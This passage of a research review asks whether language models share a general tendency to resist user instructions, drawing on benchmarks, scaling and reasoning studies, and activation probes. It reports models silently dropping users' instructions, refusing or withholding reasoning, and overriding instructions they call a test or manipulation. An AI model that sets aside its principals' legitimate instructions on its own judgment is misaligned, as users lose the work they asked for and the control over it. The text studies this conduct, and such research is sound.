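The models were less accurate on both tasks when the passage contradicted their stored knowledge. This suggests that they sometimes relied on stored knowledge when told to use only the passage, and often took their answer from the passage when told to ignore it. A general tendency to return to stored knowledge would explain the first failure but should have prevented the second.

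GPT-5.2, the newest of the six models, also did worse on both tasks when the passage contradicted its stored knowledge. On the context-only task, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible contradiction than with a passage that agreed. On the memory-only task, its accuracy fell from 89% to 34% when the contradiction was plausible and to 72% when it was implausible.

Adding an explanation raised context-only accuracy in three of the four models in the table and lowered memory-only accuracy in all four. A single tendency to resist instructions can't easily account for these opposite effects. A simpler account is that explanations make a model rely more on the passage, which is correct in the context-only task and wrong in the memory-only task. If so, how much a model relies on a text could be a fairly general property, even though its failures to follow instructions depend on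 the task.

Contradictions made little difference when the model only had to copy the sentence that answered the question. In the version published at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Sun and colleagues conclude that the harm to performance depends on both how much knowledge a task requires and how plausible the contradiction is.

The context-only result is less certain than the memory-only one. In a separate experiment on instruction wording, the memory-only drop appeared again, but Mistral-7B's context-only result reversed under the neutral wording, at 45% with agreeing passages and 58% with plausibly contradicting ones. The scores also aren't a sound basis for ranking the models, because each model answered questions about its own beliefs, from 177 for OLMo2-7B to 7,250 for GPT-5.2.

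Of the tasks in these studies, the context-only task comes closest to measuring a silent return to the task default, because a model that fails it gives the answer it would normally give, and the score depends only on which option it picks. A model that fails the memory-only task instead abandons its normal answer.

Models that score other models' responses can fail in the same way. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4o to judge whether responses matched a reference answer. In one case, the response accurately repeated a passage that advised polishing a decayed tooth with sandpaper, and GPT-4o marked it wrong because the advice was harmful. A judge like this could also mark responses to Inverse IFEval's Counterfactual Answering questions wrong even when they follow the passage correctly.

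### Resistance in the open

The models in these experiments mostly failed without comment, or the scoring ignored any comment they made. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) recorded what six newer models did when they didn't simply comply. Each item had an ordinary version and a version with an added instruction. All six models judged every response without knowing which model wrote it. The most common verdict counted, excluding the verdict of the model that wrote the response.

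The items were requests of three kinds, with 100 of each. The first kind was for an inappropriate tone, such as excessive cheerfulness in a message to a friend whose father had just died. The second was for the model to show its reasoning before answering. The third was for practical advice without ethical considerations, for instance on limiting the damage to oneself after missing a work deadline.

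The table shows the number of responses out of 100. The last column counts responses that appeared to comply but still contained some of the ethical content the user had asked the model to leave out.

| Model | Wrong tone: refuses | Show reasoning: withholds it | No ethics: objects but complies | No ethics: refuses | No ethics: includes it anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91 | 0 | 17 | 8 | 10 |
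| GPT-5 | 89 | 99 | 5 | 16 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 61 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 23 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |

Opus and GPT-5 refused most often on the first kind of item and were almost the only models to resist openly on the third. This is some evidence of a general disposition to resist, at least for requests that conflict with a model's values. But four models scored 0 or 1 for open resistance on the third kind, so those items can't rank them.

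The second kind shows how specific resistance can be. On 99 of the 100 items, GPT-5 answered the question but withheld its reasoning, while the other five models never withheld theirs. This looks more like a rule about one type of request than a general reluctance to follow instructions. Each of the six models also adopted a requested style on at least 18 of 20 further items, so they readily gave up a formatting default.

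Users can see an open objection, which makes it different from a silent return to the default. The last column is a closer measure of silent returns, and the models rank quite differently on it. Llama never openly objected to leaving ethics out, but it included ethical content on 18 items, the most of any model. Silent resistance was also harder to measure, because the judges agreed well on whether a model had openly resisted but much less on whether a response that appeared to comply had left the ethics out (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement).

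### Instructions to accept less

*The Pushback Paradox* (Bühler, Exler and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 models respond to opposite instructions in two versions of one task, which lasts up to 15 rounds. In the first version, the model can take one marshmallow at any time or wait until the end and get two, and the user tells it to take the marshmallow now. In the second, a model that starts taking at once gets one marshmallow per round, or 15 in total, while a model that waits until the end gets only three, and the user tells it to wait. Both instructions therefore oppose the choice that yields more marshmallows. Each model received each instruction in 20 separate conversations.

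Seven of the twelve models mostly followed both the instruction to take the marshmallow and the instruction to wait. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both almost every time, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 resisted only the instruction to take it. Qwen3-30B-A3B took the marshmallow whenever the user told it to. When told to wait, it always waited at least 14 rounds, but in 13 conversations it took the marshmallow in the last round, and its explanations showed that it had misread the task as already over. Scoring only the final action would have counted this error as resistance.

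If we count Qwen's mistake as waiting, both models that resisted the instruction to wait were among the four that resisted the instruction to take. That overlap would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence for a general tendency to resist, especially because three of the four are versions of Claude.

Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 both waited in all 40 of their conversations. Bühler and colleagues describe them as models that a user can stop but not exploit, but a general preference for waiting would have produced the same results. The benchmark lacks conversations without an instruction, which could have ruled out this explanation.

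A model that resists here probably does what it would have done without the instruction, as in a silent return to the default, but it also gives a reason with every choice. In 11 of the 19 conversations in which Opus 4.6 took the marshmallow after the user told it to wait, the model described the instruction as a test or an attempt at manipulation. A user who read those replies would know that the model had deliberately set the instruction aside.

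Camassa and Shiller also tested three of the models, although the Qwen releases may differ. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model followed the instruction, with Qwen's misread final rounds counted as waiting.

| Model | Scripted replies, fixed-output | Scripted replies, task-based | Told to take | Told to wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 | 0 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 | 0 | 100 |
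| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 42 | 100 | 100 |

Opus 4.6 followed more instructions than Qwen when earlier replies conflicted with them, but far fewer when following them meant a smaller reward. The two Claude models scored within 8 points of each other in both groups of scripted conversations, but 95 points apart when told to wait. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but no ranking of the models by resistance fits all four columns.

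## Whether size and reasoning move every task the same way

Measuring correlations between tasks requires many unrelated models, and most of the studies above had too few. An experimenter can get a different kind of evidence from a single model by changing one thing about it and checking how its performance on each task shifts. The two best-studied changes are making the model larger and having it write out its reasoning before answering.

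Suppose reasoning lowers a model's resistance from 60% to 20% when the instruction asks for a wrong option, but raises it from 30% to 50% on another task. If a single tendency caused the resistance on both tasks, reasoning would have to weaken and strengthen it at once. Psychologists call such a pair of opposite effects a dissociation.

Someone who believes in a general disposition could still explain why size and reasoning affect tasks differently. A rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move, so a lack of change on one task is weak evidence against a general disposition, although this can't explain rates that move in opposite directions. Increasing size or adding reasoning may also have two competing effects. For example, a larger model may have stronger habits but also be better at following unusual instructions, and the stronger effect could vary by task. Finally, one of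 the tasks may not measure resistance at all.

### Larger models and stronger habits

The early evidence on size comes largely from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes the 11 winning tasks, chosen from 99 entries. Several of the winners set an instruction against a habit. In Redefine, the model must give the first digit of π after being told to treat π as 462. In Memo Trap, it must complete a quotation that starts "Absence makes the heart grow" so that it ends in "heavy". In Resisting Correction, it must repeat a sentence that contains a mistake. The model's answer is whichever of two continuations it rates as more probable, so guessing scores 50%.

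On Redefine, the largest model in every family did worse than the smallest. On Memo Trap, GPT-4 scored below chance and below every GPT-3 model. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in pretraining and less on the prompt. The contest selected tasks on which larger models did worse, though, so its winners don't show that such tasks are common.

The pattern didn't always continue at larger sizes. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, ran the same tasks on Google's PaLM models, the largest of which had about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. On six of the eleven tasks, accuracy fell with size and then rose again, forming a U shape. The table gives the percentage of items on which PaLM followed the instruction, for the five tasks that come closest to testing resistance to conflicting instructions.

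| Task | 1B | 8B | 62B | 540B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Resisting Correction | 92.6 | 72.8 | 76.7 | 82.7 |
| Questions with an added "not" | 43.7 | 46.3 | 29.0 | 40.0 |
| Breaking a repeated pattern | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

When the prompt had no solved example of the task, accuracy fell by 13 points on Redefine between 62B and 540B and rose by 6 to 11 points on the next three tasks. None of these four started near 0% or 100%, so size seems to have had truly different effects on them under that prompt. With one solved example, however, the 540B model did better than the 62B model on all five tasks, including a small gain on Redefine (from 67% to 69%).

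Wei and colleagues offer an explanation that is compatible with resistance being a general disposition. In their account, each task contains an easier "distractor" task, such as completing a famous quotation. Small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the distractor, and large models can ignore the distractor and do what the prompt asks. If models start to ignore the distractor at a different size for each task, performance on two tasks can move in opposite directions over some range of sizes, even if one ability eventually improves both. They call this speculative and didn't test it.

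### Flipped labels

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that larger models were better at setting aside the usual meanings of labels. Their prompts contained 16 examples of each label with the labels swapped, so that positive reviews were labeled "negative" and the reverse, but didn't state this rule. The test items kept their normal labels, so a model that follows the examples should get most of them wrong. Across six two-label tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels in the prompt to 22.5% with swapped ones, while small models mostly stayed at or above chance.

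Size can't be the whole explanation, because the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, never fell clearly below chance. Lu and colleagues counted it as a "small" model because it behaved like the small ones, which makes the claim about size partly circular.

The number of examples in the prompt could explain much of the difference between these results and those on Redefine. PaLM partly adopted flipped labels, with its accuracy against the original labels falling to 31%, while its largest version did worst on redefined symbols. The flipped-label prompts contained 32 examples, whereas the Redefine prompt contained none, and adding a single example was enough to stop performance on Redefine from getting worse with model size.

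Instruction tuning also had mixed effects. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, never scored below chance on swapped labels at any size. McKenzie and colleagues found that the decline on Resisting Correction was steeper in two families with extra training of this kind. But one of those families included one of the few larger models that had any success at breaking a repeated pattern. The type of training data seems to matter. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) replaced the natural labels in the training examples with arbitrary symbols, and this restored the ability to follow swapped labels, although the training included none.

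### Size in newer models

All of these models are several generations old. In the newer Qwen3.5 family, the largest model showed far less resistance than the smallest on all three tasks. *Inverse IFEval* allows a broader check because it includes Qwen3 models with 30 and 235 billion parameters. Among the Instruct versions, which answer without extended reasoning, the larger model scored higher on all eight types of question in both English and Chinese. Among the Thinking versions, the larger model scored higher in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

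Among current models, larger ones therefore seem to handle most kinds of unusual instructions better. A common cause such as general ability would explain this as well as a disposition would.

Scripted conversations are an exception. Camassa and Shiller found that the larger Gemma-3 followed fewer fixed-output instructions than the smaller one, and that the larger Qwen3 followed fewer in both groups of conditions. The competing answer in these conversations comes from the prompt, so a model better at continuing patterns could well do worse.

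The label "small model" can also obscure very small differences. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models matched the swapped labels on 52% of film reviews in one dataset and 53% in another, about what guessing would give. It also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but that rate counts predictions that match both the true label and the swapped one, which is impossible when every label is swapped.

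Larger models also do worse than smaller ones on some ordinary questions. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 such problems out of 1,485. On these, models with at most 10 billion parameters averaged 66%, and models with at least 70 billion averaged 42%. A large gap was almost inevitable because the problems were selected as ones on which small models did better. The problems also need not involve conflicting instructions.

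### Where reasoning helps

The effect of reasoning differs across tasks more clearly than the effect of size does. The table shows how many percentage points the Thinking version of each Qwen3 model gained or lost on *Inverse IFEval* compared with the Instruct version.

| Type | 30B, English | 30B, Chinese | 235B, English | 235B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately Incorrect Answers | +43 | +87 | +37 | +74 |
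| Intentional Textual Flaws | +33 | +53 | +21 | +46 |
| Counter-Conventional Formatting | +15 | +14 | +36 | +30 |
| Counterfactual Answering | +27 | +19 | +17 | +17 |
| Mid-turn Instruction Modification | +21 | +28 | +6 | +25 |
| Code without Comments | −1 | +22 | −6 | +12 |
| Instructional Induction | +10 | +10 | −6 | +6 |
| Question Correction | −16 | −16 | −29 | −28 |

Five types improved in all four comparisons, and Question Correction got worse in all four. The Instruct models scored 27% to 45% on Question Correction, so the fall isn't a ceiling effect. The two versions seem to be separate releases, so differences in training may explain some of these changes. They can't explain all of the benefit, because a Doubao model whose thinking mode users can switch on and off also got its best overall score with the mode on.

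But Question Correction contains no unusual instruction. Someone who thinks resistance is a general disposition could therefore argue that it doesn't measure resistance, and that thinking reduced resistance on most of the types that do.

Reasoning also helped in scripted conversations. Camassa and Shiller compared two models with and without reasoning, and both models did better with it in both groups of conditions.

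| Model | Fixed-output: without | With reasoning | Task-based: without | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 64 | 57 | 92 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 68 | 4 | 60 |

The gains also changed how the two models compared. Without reasoning, Hermes followed far fewer instructions than GPT-5.2 in both groups. With reasoning, Hermes was slightly ahead on fixed outputs but still well behind on task-based ones. So a ranking made without reasoning may not hold when a user turns reasoning on.

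Hermes sometimes reasoned correctly about the conflict and worked out what the instruction required, but still printed the scripted answer. Misreading can't explain those failures.

Wei and colleagues found that reasoning helped PaLM on some tasks and hurt it on others. They compared a prompt containing one solved example with a prompt that also included the reasoning for that example. For the 540B model, the reasoning raised accuracy from 0.2% to 52% on breaking a repeated pattern and from 66% to 83% on Memo Trap. It lowered accuracy from 73% to 33% on a rounding task, where the instruction asks for significant figures and the tempting wrong answer uses decimal places. The loss is hard to interpret because the scoring also changed. Without reasoning, the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, but with reasoning they required the generated answer to match exactly. The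 sample reasoning also showed the model how to handle the conflict, which most users' prompts don't do.

### Altered problems

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, found the opposite effect when they changed the conditions of well-known problems. In one puzzle, a pair of rabbits is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. A reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and produced the Fibonacci sequence, the answer to the famous version. In another case, they specified in the prompt that the puzzle was not a Tower of Hanoi problem, and the model interpreted the "not" as a typo.

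The set contains 164 items. To make the mathematical ones, a language model wrote five altered versions of each of 90 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 130 hard problems from the MATH500 test. A second model kept only versions that were valid and solvable and had a different answer from the original, and a human annotator checked those. This left 84 of the 1,100 versions. The other 80 items are altered versions of ten kinds of classic puzzle, and most have trivial solutions.

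To separate misreading from overriding, Jang and colleagues had a language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each response had taken in the altered conditions. They then calculated accuracy on those responses only:

$$\text{p-pass@1} = \frac{\text{correct responses that took in the conditions}}{\text{all responses that took in the conditions}}$$

Like IFFR, this measure is calculated from each model's own selection of responses. The table shows this accuracy as a percentage, without and with reasoning. The first and fourth rows compare related models, and the other rows each compare two modes of a single model.

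| Model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 | Altered puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 59 → 49 | 56 → 48 | 41 → 39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45 → 33 | 51 → 35 | 74 → 38 |
| Qwen3-235B | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 / R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |

Accuracy fell in every cell, but many of the drops were smaller than the margins of error, roughly 5 to 8 points on the mathematical items. Both Qwen3 models fell by far more than that. Gemini barely changed, except possibly on AIME, so reasoning doesn't necessarily cause this problem. OpenAI's results were less uniform. On altered MATH500 problems, the reasoning model o3-mini reached 50%, ahead of both GPT-4o versions that Jang and colleagues tested.

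Qwen3-32B was also run with a limit on how long it could think, which is a better test than comparing two modes. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, it scored 31% on the original AIME problems and 54% on the altered versions. When it could think freely, it scored 75% on the originals and 33% on the altered versions. A general loss of ability can't explain the drop on the altered problems, because longer thinking made the model much better at the familiar ones.

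A wrong answer in this test isn't necessarily the answer to the original problem, so p-pass@1 can count ordinary mistakes as overriding. Jang and colleagues have some evidence that the familiar solution caused the errors. They checked whether each paragraph of a model's reasoning was closer in meaning to the solution of the original problem or the altered one. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original, then dropped sharply.

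### Ordinary constraints and instructions about how to reason

Reasoning can also hurt when models must follow ordinary rules about the answer, not only when they face altered problems, so the type of task doesn't fully explain when reasoning helps. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, asked models to reason step by step before answering IFEval prompts, which impose requirements such as a word limit. Scores fell for 13 of 14 models, and Llama-3-8B lost the most, dropping from 75% to 59%. Every model also did worse on ComplexBench, a benchmark that combines several dependent constraints.

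Weaker models account for most of the large losses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's IFEval score fell from 90.6% to 90.2% whether the researchers prompted it to reason or used its thinking version. DeepSeek R1 scored 83.3%, against 85.2% for V3. Training a strong model to reason seems to lower its IFEval score only slightly.

Li and colleagues also read more than 1,500 responses to find out which constraints reasoning affected. Reasoning helped models produce a required format and follow word-level rules that oppose a default, such as using the letter q six times or leaving out the final punctuation. It hurt when the model focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful comment that broke one. The rules that suffered also include unusual requests, such as writing entirely in lowercase, so whether a rule opposes a habit can't fully explain which rules reasoning hurts.

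*Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with MathIF, a benchmark that adds constraints to math problems. Longer reasoning and training for reasoning often made models less likely to follow the constraints. A long solution gives a model more to attend to besides the constraint, so these failures may be closer to forgetting than to resistance.

An instruction can also apply to the reasoning itself. *ReasonIF* (2025) finds that reasoning models follow such instructions poorly. It suggests that their training rewards correct final answers largely regardless of how the model reaches them.

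*Compliance versus Sensibility* (Tan, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) set up a sharper conflict by telling models to use a type of reasoning, such as induction or deduction, that didn't suit the task. The models tended to use the type that suited the task instead. Their confidence dropped when the instruction and the task conflicted, which suggests that they detected the conflict. Accuracy often stayed high even when a model did use the unsuitable type. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely partly on memory, and that larger models do so more. An experiment that scores only the final answer would miss this resistance to the instructed type of reasoning.

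### Output rules and premises

The most likely explanation for the difference between the cases is where the conflict lies. In Deliberately Incorrect Answers, the unusual part is a rule about the output, and a model that reasons can draft an answer, compare it with the rule and change it. In the rabbit puzzle, the unusual part is a premise, and reasoning gives the model more chances to replace it with a familiar one and then correctly solve a different puzzle from the one it was given.

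Two results show that this answer is incomplete. Thinking raised the Qwen3 scores by 17 to 27 points on Counterfactual Answering, in which a passage gives false information. In *Absurd World*, Albright, Muktadir and colleagues (2026) changed the rules of a football shootout, for example by awarding a point for each miss, and asked models who had won. Two reasoning models were right every time without examples, while the other models averaged about 90% and were more sensitive to the changed rules. One of the two was a version of DeepSeek R1, which did worse than V3 on the altered puzzles. The prompts told all the models to show their working, so writing out steps doesn't by itself explain the reasoning models' advantage.

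Both of these tests make clear to the model that the odd premise is intended. The counterfactual question tells the model not to correct anything, and the football prompt states the odd rule as part of the game. The football task also has no familiar solution for the model to fall back on, because the commentary for each match is random, though a counterfactual question does have a familiar answer, such as the novel's real author. Jang and colleagues' items look like well-known problems with a mistake in them, and a reader who had seen the original might also suspect a typo. But three hints to the effect that there was no typo raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the altered AIME problems only from 33% to between 38% and 45%, so familiarity with the original solution probably matters too.

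Reasoning therefore seems to help when the model can check its answer against an explicit rule, and to hurt when the model can turn an unusual problem into a familiar one. This explanation fits most of the results, but nobody has tested it by keeping the question fixed and moving the same conflict from the premises to the output rule.

With thinking, Qwen3-235B became 36 points less accurate on altered puzzles in one study and 37 points better at giving deliberately incorrect answers in another, although the studies may have used different releases of the model. One tendency can't easily explain both changes, which limits how far a general disposition could extend. A narrower tendency to resist explicit instructions about the answer could still exist, because thinking reduced resistance to most of those instructions.

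The harm from reasoning also varies between models. Thinking hurt Qwen3 most on Question Correction, but OpenAI reasoning models have the four highest English scores on that type of task. If a hospital turned on thinking to summarize its clinical notes, the summaries might be more faithful, as the Counterfactual Answering scores suggest, or the model might treat an unusual symptom as a typing error. To find out, the hospital would need to test its chosen model on notes with thinking on and off.

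## Evidence from inside the model

Test scores can't show whether two failures have the same cause. With open models, researchers can also study the numbers a model computes on the way to its answer. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called activations, for every token. If one tendency causes resistance on many tasks, the same pattern should appear in the activations when the model resists on any of them.

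### Four methods

A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To build one for compliance, they collect activations from many responses, label each response by whether it obeyed the instruction, and find the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. The weights define a direction in the space of activations. If resistance is a general disposition, one direction should separate resisting from complying on every kind of task.

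Transfer is a stricter test, in which researchers train a probe on one task and apply it to another without retraining. If the tasks share a signal, a probe trained on wrong-option questions should also predict whether the model will double a sum. Separate probes that each work on their own task wouldn't be evidence of a shared signal, because they could be detecting different signals.

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers can subtract the part of each activation that lies along the probe's direction, then measure how the model's behavior changes. If resistance is a general disposition, removing a direction found on one task should also change resistance on other tasks.

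In steering, researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the original activation, $\mathbf{d}$ is the direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. A direction for a general disposition should raise or lower compliance on every task by more than a random direction of the same length does.

All four methods examine one model at a time, so none of them can show that some models resist more than others.

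### New topics but not new instructions

In *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?* (2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model would follow an instruction, using activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They chose five types of instruction from IFEval, such as including certain keywords, avoiding them, or ending with a specified sentence, and paired each type with the same 100 writing tasks, such as a CV or a joke about a programmer.

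The table shows each probe's AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table also shows the percentage of instructions each model followed with and without steering.

| Model | AUROC, new writing tasks | AUROC, new instruction types | Followed (%) | With random direction | With probe's direction |
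|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.77 | 0.52 | 57 | 55 | 59 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 61 | 54 | 65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 58 | 56 | 64 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 71 | 63 | 74 |

The probes carried over to new writing tasks but did little better than guessing on new types of instruction. Using 25 types instead of five didn't help. A "task" in this experiment is only a topic to write about. Picking a wrong option and doubling a sum differ more like two types of instruction than two topics, so the result favours the task-specific explanation.

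Even the transfer to new writing tasks may be less impressive than it looks. Heo and colleagues seem to have trained and tested each probe on all five instruction types together, so a probe could score well just by recognising the type. Suppose a model obeys 90 of 100 instructions of one type and 40 of 100 of another. A probe that recognises only the type would get an AUROC of 0.77, the same as the Llama-2 7B probe. It would do equally well on new tasks but fail on new types, which is the pattern in the table. Separate scores for each type on new tasks would show whether this happened.

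Steering along the probe's direction raised compliance by 2 to 6 points, while steering along random directions lowered it. This is fair evidence that the direction affects behaviour. But the probe was trained on all five types, so its direction could combine several type-specific signals.

Heo and colleagues also investigated what the direction represents. They took 20 prompts with forbidden keywords and changed each in three ways, by using a more familiar task, simplifying the instruction, or rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. In both Llama-2 models, rewording produced the activation shift most closely aligned with the direction. *No Answer Needed* (2025) shows that a probe can sometimes predict from a question alone whether a model will answer correctly, so a compliance probe might only be detecting difficulty. The rewording result makes that less likely here. It also suggests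 that the signal depends on the particular prompt and not on a stable tendency of the model, which should survive a change of wording.

### Nine tasks and a general probe

In *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026) tested for a shared signal across a wider range of instructions. Their nine tasks include writing a sentence with a given number of words, describing something in JSON (a structured data format), avoiding a word, and writing in a formal style. They used three models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained probes to tell correct responses from incorrect ones, with a specialist probe for each task and a general probe for all nine.

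| Mean accuracy | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character-count specialist (highest) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Topic specialist (lowest) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Average of the nine specialists | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| General probe | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

Rocchetti and Ferrara conclude that the models have no universal mechanism for following instructions, partly because the general probe did worse on average than the specialists. However, it beat the topic specialist in all three models and came closer to the specialists' average in the larger models. Measured by accuracy above the 0.5 expected from guessing, the general probe reached 61% of the specialists' average in Qwen, 72% in Gemma and 83% in Llama. Larger models may therefore have more of a shared signal, but Rocchetti and Ferrara attribute the improvement to better-organised separate skills. Three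 models from three families are too few to determine which explanation is right.

Some probes trained on a single task transferred well to other tasks. In Llama, the topic probe was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and on avoiding a word. Other probes worked only on their own task. This looks more like clusters of related tasks than complete separation, but the clusters differed between models. For example, the three formatting and counting tasks grouped together in Gemma but not in Llama.

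The researchers then removed the information that one task's probe used and measured how much another task's probe suffered. They trained a probe, removed its direction, trained another on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell below 55%. They measured the damage as a normalised drop in accuracy:

$$D = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0 - 0.5}$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_1$ are the probe's accuracy before and after the removal. If a probe's accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.70, the drop is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5, so the probe has lost half its advantage over guessing. A weak probe that falls from 0.60 to 0.55 also gets 0.5, which makes the measure unstable for tasks with low accuracy.

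Most removals had little effect on other tasks, and the dependencies mostly ran in one direction. For example, Llama's topic probe relied on information from the sentiment and word-exclusion tasks. Removing the general probe's information barely affected most of the specialist probes. This is Rocchetti and Ferrara's best evidence against a shared signal, because removing a signal that all the specialists relied on should have harmed them.

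### Recognising a mismatch is not resisting

Rocchetti and Ferrara passed a fixed set of texts through the model being studied, rather than having it write responses during the experiment. Some of the texts came from four language models and others from existing sources such as news articles and product reviews. Each incorrect response was a correct response to a different request, such as a 20-word sentence after a request for five words.

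This design prevents a probe from succeeding just by recognising positive reviews, because a positive review is correct after a request for one and incorrect after a request for a negative one. The probe has to detect whether the text matches the request. But a model that is only processing a prepared text has no opportunity to resist. It could detect the mismatch perfectly and still break the instruction when writing its own answer, much as Hermes-4 sometimes did in Camassa and Shiller's scripted conversations.

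The prepared texts also undermine Rocchetti and Ferrara's conclusion that the models don't plan compliance in advance. That conclusion was based on the probes doing no better than chance before the response began. In these models, later text can't affect the activations for earlier text, so when the same prompts precede correct and incorrect responses equally often, the activations before the response contain nothing that could tell the two apart. Heo and colleagues used responses the models had written themselves and got scores of 0.74 to 0.88 at the same point.

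A general probe can also do worse than specialist probes when the tasks share a signal. Suppose the activations on each of the nine tasks contain two independent, noisy signals of compliance, one common to all the tasks and one specific to that task. Either signal alone is right 84% of the time. A specialist that combines them is right 92% of the time, while a general probe that relies on the shared signal stays at 84%. Removing the shared signal would lower the specialist's accuracy by only 8 points, a normalised drop of about 0.19. The actual procedure removed directions repeatedly, so a strong shared signal should have produced a larger drop. But each probe came from the layer where it worked best, and Rocchetti and Ferrara acknowledge that applying a direction from one layer to activations from another adds noise. They also measured the effect on other probes, not on what the models wrote.

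Weak transfer can depend on the prompt too. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) studied probes that separate true statements from false ones. One probe trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to factual statements when the prompt contained no instruction. When the prompt asked the model to assess truth, the same kind of probe reached an AUROC of 0.96. If the researchers had tried only the prompt without an instruction, they might have concluded that the two tasks share very little.

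Lack of ability can have a similar effect. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) notes that if a model can't do a task, it may not represent the instruction for it in the usual way. Its researchers therefore first checked whether models could do the tasks, and separately measured whether each answer was of the right type, even if it was wrong. Because Rocchetti and Ferrara used prepared texts, they could probe a model on tasks it might not be able to do, which could explain part of the gap between their smallest and largest models.

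### One layout, different parts

Another way to look for a shared mechanism is to compare a model before and after instruction tuning. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copied small pieces of an instruction-tuned model into its base version, one at a time, and checked whether the base model's activations moved towards the direction that an instruction produces in the tuned model. They found that direction by averaging the difference between activations on prompts with the instruction and on the same prompts without it.

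One study examined six IFEval instructions, including writing in capitals, avoiding commas and adding a title, in three pairs of Llama models. All six showed the same layout. In the early layers, individual units called neurons seemed to carry the information that an instruction was present. Attention heads, which move information between tokens, gathered it in the middle layers, and neurons in later layers turned it into output.

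The most important neurons and heads for one instruction overlapped only a little with those for another. When Sun and colleagues restored the 2,000 most important early neurons for one instruction, that instruction usually recovered the most, while the others recovered partly or hardly at all. They describe this as a common template with partly task-specific components.

The common template is weak evidence for a general disposition, because many behaviours may depend on early layers to detect something, middle layers to move it and late layers to produce text. The experiment did not test behaviours unrelated to instructions for comparison. The partial recovery across instructions is more relevant, because it shows that some of the same parts of the model affect several instructions. However, the researchers kept only six IFEval instructions and dropped the others because their directions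 were too weak to steer the model reliably. Those six may be more alike than instructions in general.

*Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes a more unified control. The researchers told models to answer either from a text or from what they already knew, when the two disagreed. In each model, a single direction in one layer determined which source the model used. They found this direction in a fine-tuned version, but it also worked in the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same family. One control can therefore cover many different facts within one kind of conflict, but it is unknown whether the same direction would make a model choose a wrong option or double a sum.

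### Steering when instructions compete

In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) looked for a control that worked across different sources of authority. Zeng gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of incompatible constraints like those in Geng and colleagues' experiment. In some prompts, as in that experiment, one constraint came from the system message and the other from the user. In the rest, the user's message contained both constraints and attributed them to a chief executive and an intern, a scientific journal and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority of people.

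Before the model responded, probes predicted which constraint it would follow, with AUROCs above 0.89. The directions for the three social conflicts were similar to one another but nearly unrelated to the direction for the system-user conflict. This again suggests clusters, with one signal for social authority and another for message roles. However, Geng and colleagues found that this model strongly prefers certain constraints, such as long responses over short ones, so a probe could score well by detecting which side asked for the preferred constraint.

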